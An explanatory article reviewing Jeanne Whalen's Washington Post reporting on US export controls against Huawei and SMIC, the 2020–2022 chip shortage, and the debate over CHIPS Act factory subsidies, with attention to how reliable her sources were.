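# Jeanne Whalen's reporting on computer chips and US export controls on China

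## Who Jeanne Whalen is and the trade rules she wrote about

Jeanne Whalen is a business journalist who covered the upheaval in world trade for The Washington Post from 2018 and has since returned to The Wall Street Journal, where she spent most of her earlier career. Much of her work at the Post was about computer chips, or semiconductors, which are small pieces of silicon with up to billions of transistors, the switches that let a chip compute or store data. From 2019 she reported on the US campaign against Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. She later covered the worldwide chip shortage, the funding Congress approved for new American chip factories, and the Biden administration's October 2022 controls on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China.

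Export law was the US government's main tool against the Chinese chip industry in those years, and readers need to know a few of its terms to follow Whalen's stories.

### From Moscow to the trade beat

Whalen, a graduate of Cornell University, joined the Journal in Moscow in 1999. Stefanie Ilgenfritz, then head of the paper's health and science team, wrote in a staff announcement published by Talking Biz News, a business journalism website, that Whalen's subjects there ran "from oil to oligarchs to Moscow's secret drag-racing society". In 2004 Whalen moved to London, where she covered drug companies and health care for nearly ten years, including the growing trade in fake malaria and cancer medicines. She then went to New York as a deputy in the health and science group.

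The Post announced her hiring in June 2018 in a memo reproduced in *WSJ's Whalen to join Washington Post biz news desk* (Roush, 2018). The editors David Cho and Zach Goldfarb described a new job that would involve wide travel, created at a time when the United States was upending its trade relationships. They mentioned that she was on the Journal team that was a 2016 Pulitzer Prize finalist for its coverage of drug pricing, and that she had written about the opioid crisis, including China's role in supplying fentanyl. She had also written for the Financial Times, the Moscow Times and Advertising Age. She started on 9 July.

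Her title was global business reporter, as given in *Jeanne Whalen*, a profile on the website of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. She was never the Post's technology reporter, and she covered business broadly. The media database Prowly's *Jeanne Whalen* page lists stories from her last months at the Post on an $8.5 billion federal award to the chipmaker Intel, the Arizona building boom that followed the chip subsidies, union votes at car plants in Tennessee and Alabama, weak demand for electric cars, and rents in mobile-home parks. She had earlier covered oil, politics and medicines, so it is reasonable to look to the engineers and analysts she quoted for the technical judgements in her chip stories.

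She left the Post between spring 2024 and spring 2025. One of the latest stories on Prowly's list is about the 100 percent tariff on Chinese electric cars, which the Biden administration announced in May 2024. She was a Journal reporter again by the time of Apple News' *How tariffs could transform the auto industry*, an audio episode apparently from spring 2025, in which she discussed the effect of the Trump administration's tariffs on Michigan's manufacturers and workers. In December 2025, Ryan Knutson interviewed her and two of the paper's other economics reporters for The Wall Street Journal's *It's Almost 2026. How's the Economy?* (2025), a podcast episode on the year's mix of rising unemployment, tariffs and a booming stock market.

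### Licences and the Entity List

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient, usually for a stated use. Most American exports don't need one. If a sale does, the seller applies before shipping, and officials approve it, refuse it, or approve it with conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for chips and most other commercial technology. Its main list, the Commerce Control List, covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses.

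Chips are dual-use goods because the same processor can run a commercial data centre or a weapons simulation. Until 2020, BIS waived the licence requirement for dual-use exports to Chinese military firms if the items were for non-military use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). That condition was hard to enforce because Chinese industrial policy deliberately mixes civilian and military production, and BIS has had trouble inspecting buyers in China even when it had licensed the sale.

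A licence requirement is weaker than a ban, and how much weaker depends on how officials review applications. Under a "presumption of denial", an applicant can expect a refusal. Under a presumption of approval, the licence is closer to a formality. Between the two, BIS decides case by case. BIS used this discretion in August 2025 to approve sales to China of two American AI chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. BIS can also issue a general licence, which allows a class of sales to continue for a time after a control takes effect. The Congressional Research Service points out that Chinese firms may use that time to stockpile chips and tools.

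The Entity List, the best-known BIS list, names foreign companies, institutes and individuals whose activities BIS considers contrary to American national security or foreign policy, or likely to become so. Sellers need a licence to supply them with controlled goods. In 2015 BIS added China's National University of Defense Technology for supporting the country's supercomputing programmes and related nuclear work. Cadence Design Systems, an American company that makes software for laying out chips, sold its tools to the university between 2015 and 2021. In July 2025 Cadence pleaded guilty and paid about $213 million to settle the criminal and civil charges.

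BIS added 140 Chinese entities to the list in 2024 and another 65 in two rounds in March and September 2025. The list's weakness in the years of Whalen's coverage was that a listing applied to few organisations beyond those it named. A parent company could be listed while a subsidiary or a friendly supplier was not, and some Chinese firms reorganised themselves to take advantage of this. Changxin Memory Technologies, a leading Chinese maker of memory chips, was still not on the list in September 2025 and could keep buying American chipmaking equipment.

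Partly for this reason, BIS came to use two kinds of controls. The first Trump administration mostly restricted named buyers. The Biden administration added more names, but it also restricted sales of whole categories of chips and equipment to any customer in China. The October 2022 rules are the main example.

### A chip made in Taiwan

Neither a licence requirement nor the Entity List explains how an American agency can stop a sale between two foreign companies. Suppose a Chinese company designs a chip and orders it from a Taiwanese foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. The finished chip goes from Taiwan to China without passing through the United States, so there is no American exporter. A separate American rule covers foreign goods with a large enough share of controlled American components, but this chip has hardly any. The American contribution is the machines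 that laid down and etched the chip's layers and the software that engineers used to draw its circuits.

Under the foreign direct product rule, US export controls apply to certain items made abroad with American technology, software or tools. In 2020 BIS widened the rule to cover firms in any country that used such tools to make chips for Huawei.

The outcome for the Taiwanese foundry therefore depends heavily on the customer. If the buyer is Huawei, the foundry must apply to BIS for a licence before it ships, much as a US factory would. If the buyer is an unlisted appliance maker that wants a simple washing machine controller, the foundry can ship freely, even though it uses the same American machines for both orders. Being on the Entity List restricts a buyer's access to foreign-made chips only if BIS has also applied the foreign direct product rule to that buyer. Since October 2022, a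 sufficiently powerful chip can also need a licence even if the buyer is not on any list.

A foundry in Taiwan has a practical reason to obey the US rules, because it needs a steady supply of American spare parts, software updates and new machines. BIS can cut off a foreign company that breaks the rules by putting it on the Entity List too. This leverage lasts only as long as manufacturers have no good substitute for American tools, which gives China, and to some extent everyone else, a reason to develop one.

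The rule's effectiveness also depends on what the foundry knows about an order, which may come from an intermediary with an unfamiliar name. BIS guidance requires companies to look into warning signs, or "red flags", but their liability for where a product ends up depends on what they knew. The Congressional Research Service counts this standard among the gaps in the system. In 2023 BIS extended controls to Chinese design firms that use American design software, which observers read as an attempt to stop such firms from sending advanced designs to foundries in places such as Taiwan.

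Besides acting unilaterally, the United States sought agreements with Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies also make chipmaking tools, so that their export controls on this equipment would match American ones. In 2024 it widened the foreign direct product rule again to cover chipmaking equipment and more kinds of chips, which extended the controls to South Korean firms operating in China.

### Whose word the stories rest on

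Whalen wrote news, and most of the disputable claims in her chip stories were made by other people. Her sources were anonymous officials and industry people, named analysts, company statements and her own visits to factories. How far each source can be trusted depends on the claim.

Anonymous sources are hard to avoid on this beat. American law keeps licence applications confidential, and BIS does not always act through a published rule. In 2025 it told the makers of chip-design software that they would need a licence for sales to China, then withdrew the requirement in July after Beijing agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms. During such episodes, a person inside the agency or one of the companies may be the only available source. That person can be credible on whether officials are considering a measure or an application has stalled, but is less reliable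 on what the government will finally do, because drafts change. Sources may also have their own reasons for talking, such as an official who wants to test the reaction to a plan or an executive who wants to kill it.

The Congressional Research Service is careful with such claims, writing only that BIS "reportedly" held back action against China during the 2025 tariff talks. A published rule can later confirm or refute an anonymous account of what it would contain, but there is often nothing comparable to check an account of why officials acted or failed to act. Court records offer firmer proof, but only after a long delay. Cadence pleaded guilty a decade after its sales to the Chinese university began, and a reporter who waited for such evidence would have had little to print in the meantime.

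Leaks may also affect the events they describe. BIS takes time to develop its controls, and the process can alert companies to what is coming, so Chinese buyers stock up. Newspaper stories based on advance word from an official are presumably one way they find out.

Named analysts are easier to assess because readers can look up their employer and record. They are most useful for explaining what a rule covers or which machines a factory needs. They are less reliable on whether the controls will work, which is the question reporters most want them to answer. Some people in the debate want looser controls on advanced chips, arguing that sales keep American firms competitive and Chinese customers reliant on American suppliers. Others reply that these sales would fill the gaps that hold China back. Another argument is that the controls push China to build its own industry faster.

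Much of this dispute is about what China would have done without the controls. Beijing set the goal of building a world-leading chip industry in 2014, four years before Washington began to tighten its controls, so the controls cannot have created that ambition. But they may have made Chinese companies more willing to buy from domestic suppliers they would otherwise have passed over. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, so an analyst's confident forecast in a news story is best read as a judgement about it.

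Company statements are good evidence of a company's public position, and a listed company risks legal trouble if it misleads investors about something important. But a firm facing a new restriction has reason to stress the damage to its sales, and a firm under suspicion has reason to say as little as possible. A company can also truthfully say that it complies with all export rules and still leave out the main point. For example, AMD and Nvidia both designed processors for China that fell just below the American thresholds but remained useful for developing artificial intelligence.

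A reporter can check some of those statements by visiting a factory. She can see whether a building is going up, ask workers what they do, and watch machines run, but she cannot see from the factory floor what share of the chips work, whether the plant will make money, or whether the company would have built it without a subsidy. The summary in Prowly's entry for the story on Arizona's boom credits the promise of federal funding with sparking some of the largest investments in the country's history. Supporting that causal claim requires evidence from company accounts and investment decisions as well as from the building site. Editors often write headlines and summaries, so the phrasing may not be Whalen's.

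Most of Whalen's Post stories are behind a paywall, and many readers will know them from reprints in other newspapers, some of which shortened the text. Cuts near the end can remove a company's denial or an analyst's doubts and make the opening claim seem more settled than it did in the original.

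## Huawei and SMIC: export bans aimed at single companies

The first Trump administration tightened its export controls on Huawei in stages, and each new rule closed a gap that Huawei had been using. Whalen co-wrote a story about the first exemptions, in November 2019, and another about the broadest rule, in August 2020. Between the two, the administration issued a narrower rule aimed at chips that Huawei designed itself. Whalen also wrote, as sole author, about the government's plans for SMIC, the Shanghai foundry that later made Huawei's most advanced phone chips.

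### The 2019 listing and the first licences

BIS put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, and added another 46 affiliates that August. Anyone selling them American goods now needed a licence, which BIS would deny by default. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's alert *U.S. Adds Huawei and Its Affiliates to the Entity List* (2019) explains that the requirement also covered foreign-made goods, but only those with more than about 25 percent controlled American content.

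Huawei replied that the listing would do "significant economic harm" to American companies and affect tens of thousands of American jobs. The damage was uneven. According to company data in the Los Angeles Times' *Trump's new chokehold on Huawei threatens the telecom firm* (2019), the biggest suppliers, such as Qualcomm and Broadcom, earned only a small share of their revenue from Huawei, while some smaller firms depended on it much more.

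BIS also eased the ban with a temporary general licence that let companies keep existing Huawei networks running and support phones already in use. Rural American carriers needed the extra time, and some commenters told BIS that as many as a quarter of these carriers had Huawei equipment. BIS extended the licence several times, then let it lapse in August 2020 except for a provision for security research.

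For other sales, companies had to apply for individual licences. Nakashima, Marks and Whalen (2019), in *U.S. approves first licenses for tech sales to Huawei*, reported that the Commerce Department had approved roughly a quarter of nearly 300 applications, was refusing another quarter and had not acted on the rest. The department had announced that it was issuing licences, but the figures came from a single industry official, who spoke anonymously because the information was not public. Readers could not check the figures because American law keeps applications confidential.

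Even if the count was right, it doesn't show how much the approved sales were worth. Seventy-odd approvals could cover a few minor components or a large part of Huawei's American purchases. They do suggest that officials applied the presumption of denial less strictly than the term implies. The reporters noted that the licences came while Washington was struggling to secure a wider trade deal with Beijing, but that doesn't establish why officials approved any particular sale.

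### Closing the foundry gap in May 2020

The larger gap in the 2019 listing was that Huawei could still buy some chips made abroad with American technology. Huawei designed many of its own chips through a subsidiary, HiSilicon, and ordered them from TSMC, the leading Taiwanese foundry. According to Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, these included the Kirin 980 and 990 phone processors, made at 7 nanometres, and the more advanced Kirin 1020, made at 5 nanometres. The chips were made with American software and machines but contained too little controlled American content to need a licence.

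Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross complained of exactly this in a statement on 15 May 2020, which the Los Angeles Times (2020) reported. That day BIS widened the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Under the text in the Federal Register (2020), a foreign-made chip bound for Huawei needed a licence if it met two conditions:

- The fab's essential equipment, including its testing machines, was the product of specified American technology or software.
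- The chip came from a design that Huawei or one of its listed affiliates had produced or developed.

A Kirin processor from TSMC met both. BIS let foundries ship chips without a licence if production had started before 15 May and the chips left before 14 September. Counterpoint expected TSMC to refuse new Huawei orders and clear its existing ones within the 120-day grace period. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, said Huawei was racing to receive its chips before the deadline.

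The second condition left Huawei an obvious workaround. It could no longer order its own processor from TSMC, but it could buy a standard one designed by another company, even if TSMC made it on the same machines. The law firm Skadden, in *Commerce Department's New Export-Related Restrictions Inhibit Semiconductor Design* (2020), observed that the approach seemed to spare American chipmakers, which also rely on foreign foundries. Another law firm, Orrick, in *Commerce Department Expands Export Controls Regarding Huawei* (2020), called the change considerably narrower than other proposals the government had considered. The rule looks like a deliberate compromise that hurt Huawei's ability to design chips but left much of the ordinary chip trade alone.

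### The August 2020 rule

The compromise lasted three months, until BIS dropped the design condition on 17 August. Whalen and Nakashima (2020), in *U.S. tightens restrictions on Huawei yet again*, called the change, in the reporters' own words, the administration's "harshest step yet" to keep chips from Huawei. Their story, which The Nation Thailand reprinted, described the successive rules as attempts to fix gaps in the earlier ones. Huawei responded to the original ban by buying parts made outside the United States, so Commerce first targeted foreign-made chips that Huawei had designed and was now targeting the rest.

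The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), supports that account and adds a commercial motive. BIS wrote that public comments had identified ways in which Huawei might be getting foreign chips that escaped the controls. This put sellers of comparable American goods at a disadvantage, because they had needed a licence since 2019. Commenters had also pointed out that several companies often work on one chip, which made it hard to say whether Huawei had "developed" it, a question nobody had to settle once the design condition was gone.

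From then on, a foundry using American equipment needed a licence for any chip it knew would go into a Huawei product, no matter who had designed it. It also needed one if Huawei took part in the sale in any role, such as intermediary. At the same time, BIS added 38 more Huawei affiliates to the list, many of them cloud-computing businesses.

Whether this cut Huawei off from the world's chips depended on how many fabs could operate without American technology. An unnamed industry executive told Whalen and Nakashima that none could. The executive said only three companies made the necessary design software, and all were subject to US export controls. Synopsys and Cadence were American, while Mentor Graphics belonged to Germany's Siemens but worked entirely in the United States. Fabs also needed machines from a handful of toolmakers, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA-Tencor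 in California. Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce official then at the law firm Akin Gump, agreed that American software and equipment were essential in chip factories worldwide.

Both sources' descriptions of the rule's reach were close to the published text, but the executive's forecast, "This kills Huawei", was wrong. The story included reasons to doubt it: Huawei had got round the earlier restrictions, was still reporting sales growth and had a large home market, and China was putting billions into its own chip industry.

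The reprinted story also does not mention an exception that turned out to matter. BIS would consider applications case by case if the chips could support only telecoms equipment and devices below the 5G level, such as 4G phones. It kept the presumption of denial for everything else. The rule therefore required licences very broadly but was somewhat less strict about granting them to Huawei's suppliers.

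### The industry's objection

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, told Whalen and Nakashima that the new restrictions would cause "significant disruption" to the industry. The administration had previously supported a narrower approach, and the association said it was surprised by the sudden shift. It argued that sales of ordinary commercial chips to China helped pay for research on the next generation of American chips, and that chips for phones and other consumer devices posed no threat to national security.

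Stephen Ezell of ITIF, a Washington think tank, said American firms' annual sales to Huawei were $11 billion. He agreed that the government should respond when Chinese companies broke trade rules, but warned that a blanket restriction could push China to build a chip industry that needed no foreign suppliers. Skadden had warned in May that foreign chipmakers might start looking for equipment from outside the United States.

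The government mostly answered that Huawei was evading the restrictions. In the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* (2020), Ross accused Huawei of working "through third parties" to obtain American technology. According to TechCentral, a South African news site, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said the change would stop Huawei from turning to "off-the-shelf chips".

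BIS gave a fuller answer when it refused an association's request to exempt older technology, such as radio chips made at 28 to 130 nanometres. It said officials needed to review every transaction for security concerns, as they already did for American goods. That is a reasonable argument for treating foreign and American chips alike, but a weaker answer to the point about phones. A processor in a consumer handset has little to do with the administration's main public complaint, which was that Beijing could use Huawei's network equipment to spy or disrupt infrastructure, something Huawei denied.

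### SMIC joins the list

SMIC, China's largest foundry, was the natural substitute if TSMC could no longer supply Huawei. *US mulls cutting trade with China's biggest semiconductor manufacturer* reported on 5 September 2020, less than three weeks after the new Huawei rule, that the administration was considering adding SMIC to the Entity List too. Reuters had the news first, and Whalen confirmed it on the record with Pentagon spokeswoman Sue Gough, who would not discuss the reasons for the review.

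Whalen drew possible reasons for restricting SMIC from a report by SOS International, a Virginia defence contractor. The report described a continuing relationship between SMIC and CETC, a state-owned developer of military electronics, and cited papers in which Chinese military researchers mentioned using SMIC's technology. A defence contractor is not a neutral judge of a Chinese company, but others can check the papers it cited. Whalen also cited the OECD's finding that state ownership of SMIC had risen to more than 45 percent by 2018.

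She recalled an earlier case in which officials mixed security with commerce. In 2018 BIS listed Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker that US prosecutors accused of conspiring to steal secrets from the American company Micron. BIS justified the listing partly by saying that Jinhua's plans threatened the economic survival of American firms that supplied components for military systems.

The Bureau of Industry and Security added SMIC and ten related entities to its Entity List on 18 December 2020, citing evidence of dealings with the Chinese military-industrial complex. SMIC had previously denied supporting the military. The terms were much looser than Huawei's. The bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) required a licence for every item subject to US export controls, but set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and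 below. Officials would judge everything else case by case.

The word "uniquely" greatly limited the rule. The rule clearly covered machines for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, a technology BIS named, which prints the finest patterns. But most chipmaking tools work at several nodes. A machine that SMIC could use for both 28-nanometre and 7-nanometre chips was not unique to the advanced ones, so its seller avoided the presumption of denial. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2021) added that SMIC might already own much of the technology that BIS was trying to withhold.

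News coverage of the listing changed as critics examined its details. The Nation Thailand's *U.S. bans technology exports to Chinese semiconductor and drone companies* (2020) gave the Commerce Department's explanation and mentioned no criticism of the 10-nanometre limit. Another version, ELE Times' *U.S. bans technology exports to Chinese semiconductor and drone companies* (2020), reported that security experts and some lawmakers considered the chip control "virtually meaningless". An anonymous industry executive said in the same version that only a tiny fraction of tools would face an effective ban. This claim was a little too strong, because BIS could still refuse a licence for any other tool, but it correctly identified the control's weak point.

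Neither version has a byline. Several passages in the first closely match Whalen's September article, which suggests a common origin, but news organisations reuse background paragraphs, so the match is not enough to credit her with the story.

### The phone of 2023

For a while Huawei relied on licences and old stock. The China Project's *Huawei's made-in-China smartphone has Washington scratching its head* (2023) reported that Huawei's Mate 50 phone used a 4G chip from Qualcomm, which had a US licence to sell Huawei its less advanced products. The US government stopped granting new licences in January 2023.

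In August 2023, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro. TechInsights, a firm that takes electronics apart to study them, found a new processor inside, the Kirin 9000s, which SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process. Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023) made the finding public. The finding set off what the Taipei Times (2023) described as partisan finger-pointing in Washington over the apparent failure of the sanctions.

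SMIC managed this without EUV machines. *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that SMIC had to use older deep ultraviolet machines. These print coarser patterns, so a fab has to build up fine details in several passes, which raises costs and the risk of errors. CSIS therefore doubted that SMIC could make such chips profitably in large numbers.

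SMIC also used American equipment to make the chip, Fortune (2024) reported in March. On a plain reading of the August 2020 rule, a fab with such equipment needed a licence to supply Huawei. TSMC had good reason to comply because it risked being listed itself, but SMIC was already on the list and had less to lose. The executive who told Whalen and Nakashima that the rule covered any chip made anywhere may have been right about the law, but the rule's effect depends on whether the foundry is willing to obey it.

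There were other reasons for caution about the phone. Quartz pointed out that nobody knew how many of the processors SMIC could make, and that Huawei might also have been using chips it bought from TSMC before the September 2020 deadline. The China Project reported that the phone's memory chips were made by South Korea's SK Hynix and came from a stockpile Huawei had built up before the 2020 sanctions. The processor became harder to dismiss as a one-off in April 2024, when Fortune (2024) reported that TechInsights had found a newer one, the Kirin 9010, in Huawei's Pura 70 phone and was highly confident that SMIC had made it with an enhanced 7-nanometre process.

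The company bans slowed Huawei down. In 2020 it was turning to TSMC for a 5-nanometre processor, and four years later its newest phone chip was still made at 7 nanometres. But the bans also gave SMIC a demanding customer that would probably have stayed with TSMC otherwise, much as Ezell had feared. In 2020, estimates of how long Chinese chipmakers would need to catch up ran from three years to "generations", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. SMIC reached 7 nanometres at the early end of that range, but foreign foundries had advanced further by then.

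American chips were still reaching Huawei legally five years after the original ban. Radio Free Asia's *US sanctions 37 Chinese tech firms over drones, spy balloons* reported that in May 2024 the Commerce Department revoked licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell laptop and phone chips to the company.

SMIC has kept growing since it was put on the Entity List. In 2025 it had revenue of $9.33 billion and net income of $685 million, though those totals include older chips as well as advanced ones. In December 2025 TechInsights found that the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones came from a newer SMIC process, denser than the one used for the Pura 70 but still much less dense than TSMC's 5-nanometre technology. Huawei also designs Ascend AI processors, and in September 2025 it announced new models for 2026 to 2028. It relies on SMIC to make these too, so its phones and its AI chips compete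 for the same limited supply of advanced manufacturing.

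## The chip shortage and the subsidies for American factories

The controls on Huawei were far-reaching because only a few companies make advanced chips. American manufacturers also depended on a small number of chipmakers, and late in 2020 carmakers began to run short of chips and had few places to buy more. Whalen covered the shortage through 2021 and then the federal subsidies that Congress approved partly in response.

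### Inside the Malta fab

Whalen's fullest explanation of why the shortage was so hard to end is in *Three months, 700 steps* (2021), which draws on a tour of a fab in Malta, New York. The fab belongs to GlobalFoundries, a foundry owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. The Spokesman-Review's full reprint (2021) has no byline, but a catalogue entry at Mexico's national university names Whalen as the author.

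A wafer arrives at the plant as a blank, mirror-like disc of silicon 12 inches across. The fab builds each layer of circuitry in roughly four steps:

1. A machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical.
2. A lithography machine projects the same tiny pattern across the wafer again and again, once for each future chip.
3. An etching machine cuts the patterns into the wafer.
4. Other machines deposit more chemicals on the surface and bake them on.

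The cycle then starts again with a different pattern. Christopher Belfi, who managed the automated system that carries wafers between machines, compared the result to a cake of 60 to 75 layers. Copper wires connect the layers and carry signals and power through the chip. The process takes about 700 steps and three months, and a speck of dust can ruin it.

The plant ran day and night and produced 500,000 wafers a year. It held $10 billion worth of machinery, including 20 lithography machines that cost roughly $100 million each. They came from ASML, the Dutch company whose sales to China later became a target of US policy.

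Whalen's figures imply that roughly 125,000 wafers were inside the plant at once, though she doesn't give that total herself. The plant produced 500,000 wafers a year, and each took three months to make. Wafers travel in pods of 25, so that many would fill about 5,000 pods, which fits her description of thousands of pods moving along tracks on the ceiling.

If managers had responded to the shortage by starting 10 percent more wafers the next day, customers would have received no extra chips for three months. Even then output would hardly have risen, because machines in a typical fab already run about 90 percent of the time and stop only for maintenance. Most of the extra wafers would have sat in pods until a machine was free. Even if engineers could have eliminated maintenance, output would have risen by only a ninth.

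The lithography machines had especially little spare capacity. If those 20 machines printed every layer, each had to process a wafer roughly every 20 seconds around the clock. One broke down in the summer of 2020, when the pandemic kept ASML from sending an engineer. A technician at the plant put on an augmented-reality headset so ASML's staff in the Netherlands could look inside the machine and direct the repair.

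Peter Benyon, the factory's general manager, told Whalen that quick repairs and fewer faulty chips could help a fab produce more. A large increase requires more machines or a new building. Intel says a fully equipped fab costs about $10 billion and takes about three years to build. GlobalFoundries planned to raise Malta's output by at least a quarter if it got federal money, so it had a reason to show a reporter a plant running at full capacity. But the three-month production process and expensive machines are standard across the industry, and they explain most of the delay.

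### Why chips ran short

The chip shortage began with a wrong guess about demand. In *Semiconductor shortage that has hobbled manufacturing worldwide is getting worse*, Whalen (2021) reported that chipmakers complained carmakers had cancelled orders after Covid struck. Chipmakers had an interest in blaming their customers, but their complaint fits the rest of the record. People stuck at home bought more electronics, and more kinds of products came to need chips, so there was little spare capacity when carmakers wanted chips again.

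Buyers then made demand look higher than it was by placing duplicate orders. Willy Shih, a Harvard Business School professor who specialises in manufacturing, explained the problem to Whalen in April 2021, in *Chip shortage could last beyond 2022, Intel chief says*. A carmaker facing a year's wait would order the same chip from several factories, unsure which order would come through. If it needed a million chips and ordered that many from each of three suppliers, the industry's order books would show demand for three million. Chipmakers could not tell which orders were real, so they could not easily send chips to the customers who needed them soonest.

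By September the shortage had spread to a later stage of production, in which separate plants cut finished wafers into chips and package them. Many of these plants are in Southeast Asia, and outbreaks of the Delta variant in Malaysia, Vietnam and the Philippines slowed them down. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *The Semiconductor Shortage is Getting Worse*, even Toyota, which had planned for shortages, had to cut production at 14 Japanese factories. A new fab in the United States would not have helped if its chips still had to go to Malaysia for packaging.

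C.J. Muse, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, told the Post that chip companies had "underinvested over the last five years". Older chips, which cars use in large numbers, were the least attractive to invest in. Charles Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, told the Post in January 2022 that thin profit margins on these chips make it hard to expand production, according to MITRE's summary of his comments.

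The best-known figure of the shortage came out that month, when the Commerce Department reported from a survey of 150 companies that chip users' typical stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five, according to Associated Press' *U.S. warns that computer chip shortage could shut down factories* (2022). The Press Herald reprinted the Post's story on the survey, and the Anchorage Daily News ran a shorter version (2022). Neither reprint has a byline, and the shorter one names only Tony Romm, as a contributor, so the story cannot be credited to Whalen.

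The five-day figure was the median for 25 chip users, according to Knight, in *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels*. Hutcheson, in *Inventory*, added that it covered a limited number of scarce chips and that no public company was reporting stocks that low overall. The figure is therefore a poor guide to the whole industry, but it is still relevant to the risk for a car factory, because one missing chip can stop an assembly line. The Press Herald's version gave the loss as up to 7.7 million cars in 2021. The global car industry lost about $210 billion in revenue that year, according to Leonhardt (2022), in *Chip armageddon reveals how terrifyingly fragile the U.S. supply chain actually is*.

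### "A couple of years"

Pat Gelsinger, Intel's new chief executive, told Whalen in April 2021 that the shortage would take "a couple of years" to resolve because new capacity takes that long to build. He said that Intel could make some extra car chips within six to nine months, but that these would only partly ease the shortage.

Taken literally, the forecast pointed to spring 2023, and it was fairly accurate. The shortage got worse in the autumn of 2021. In January 2022 the companies in the Commerce Department survey did not expect it to end within six months, and some executives thought it could last into 2023. By March 2024 Whalen was writing about it in the past tense. It's hard to judge the forecast more exactly because a shortage of many different chips has no single end date.

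Gelsinger's reasoning is weaker if "capacity" means the new American fabs he was promoting. Intel broke ground on two in Arizona in September 2021, and the first, Fab 52, was making chips by the autumn of 2025, well after the shortage had passed. More of the relief probably came from existing factories. The Semiconductor Industry Association told the Post in September 2021 that fabs worldwide had increased their capacity by 8 percent since early 2020 and planned to raise it by over 16 percent by the end of 2022. TSMC was increasing its output of microcontrollers, which carmakers use widely, by 60 percent in one year. Duplicate orders would also have disappeared once buyers got what they needed.

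The shortage was the immediate reason the Senate acted on subsidies, according to Roll Call (2021). Industry executives admitted at the time that federal money would do little to relieve it. The case for subsidies therefore has to rest on preparing for the next crisis or on national security.

### The argument over subsidies

Supporters of the subsidies usually began by citing the fall in the American share of world chip production, from about 37 percent in 1990 to about 12 percent by the time of the shortage. Whalen gave the later figure as 12 percent in April 2021 and 13 percent in July. A country's share can fall while its output grows, if other countries expand production faster. In her Malta story, Whalen attributed the decline in share to cheaper labour in Asia, heavy subsidies in Taiwan, South Korea and China, and investor pressure on American firms to design chips and leave the manufacturing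 to others.

Taiwan's share of chip production is a stronger argument. The island produced about 20 percent of the world's chips but over 90 percent of the most advanced ones, so a Chinese attack or blockade could cut off supplies that no other country could replace. The 90 percent figure comes from a report commissioned by the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members stood to receive the subsidies. Whalen noted this in July 2021, but the Post's story on the Commerce Department survey six months later, as printed in the Press Herald, repeated the figure without that warning.

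Other governments were already subsidizing fabs. In June 2021, just after the Senate had voted for $52 billion, an article in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette described the subsidies, citing a White House report. Taiwan covered almost half of a new fab's land and construction costs and a quarter of its equipment costs. Singapore's support cut the cost of owning a fab by more than a quarter, and China was on course to spend as much as $200 billion by 2025. The newspaper printed the article without a byline. It quotes Shih, whom Whalen had also quoted in April, but that is not enough to attribute the article to her.

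Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who led the push for the money, argued that the United States had to match such offers. ITIF (2022) argued similarly, citing an OECD study of 21 chip companies between 2014 and 2018, in which Chinese firms received 86 percent of the cheap equity that governments provided. *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, by the economists Bown and Wang (2024), explains more generally that governments hope early support will give their chip industry a lasting lead. Some also hope for another Silicon Valley, where companies benefit from having suppliers and skilled workers close by.

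Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, also wanted more American chip production, but he objected to giving $53 billion to some of the country's most profitable companies "with no strings attached". He was the only member of the Democratic caucus to vote against the bill.

Shih's doubts were more practical. He told Whalen in April that subsidies can be wasteful, and pointed out that TSMC and Samsung had spent many billions of dollars of their own on factories over many years. In June he called the American plan "worrisome" because lobbyists were securing a share for their firms while few people asked how the government would measure results. But he did not oppose spending itself. In July he told Roll Call that $52 billion was only a down payment, and that regaining leadership in manufacturing might take $500 billion and a decade.

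Dan Hutcheson, the analyst who later questioned the five-day figure, warned in Reuters' *Money no object as governments race to build chip arsenals* that too many subsidies could also produce too many factories. He recalled a crash in the 1980s that closed chip plants from Australia to South Africa. Steven Vogel, a political economist at Berkeley, favoured rebuilding American production but told Whalen that the global supply chain had huge efficiency benefits. He said American plants would struggle to match Asian ones on price and quality.

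Much of the dispute is about what companies would have built without the subsidies. Thomas Sonderman, who ran the Minnesota chipmaker SkyWater, said in the June article that his company would add equipment with or without federal help because demand was soaring. He said SkyWater could double output in six to 12 months with the help, but that the expansion would otherwise take years.

### Following the money

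At a virtual White House meeting in April 2021, carmakers argued for reserving some of the proposed chip funding for car chips, and other industries objected. President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022. It provided $52.7 billion for chip manufacturing and research, according to Marketplace (2024). The first large award went to GlobalFoundries in February 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the company would use part of the $1.5 billion award to build a new fab at Malta, and the Post noted that the project was partly for car chips.

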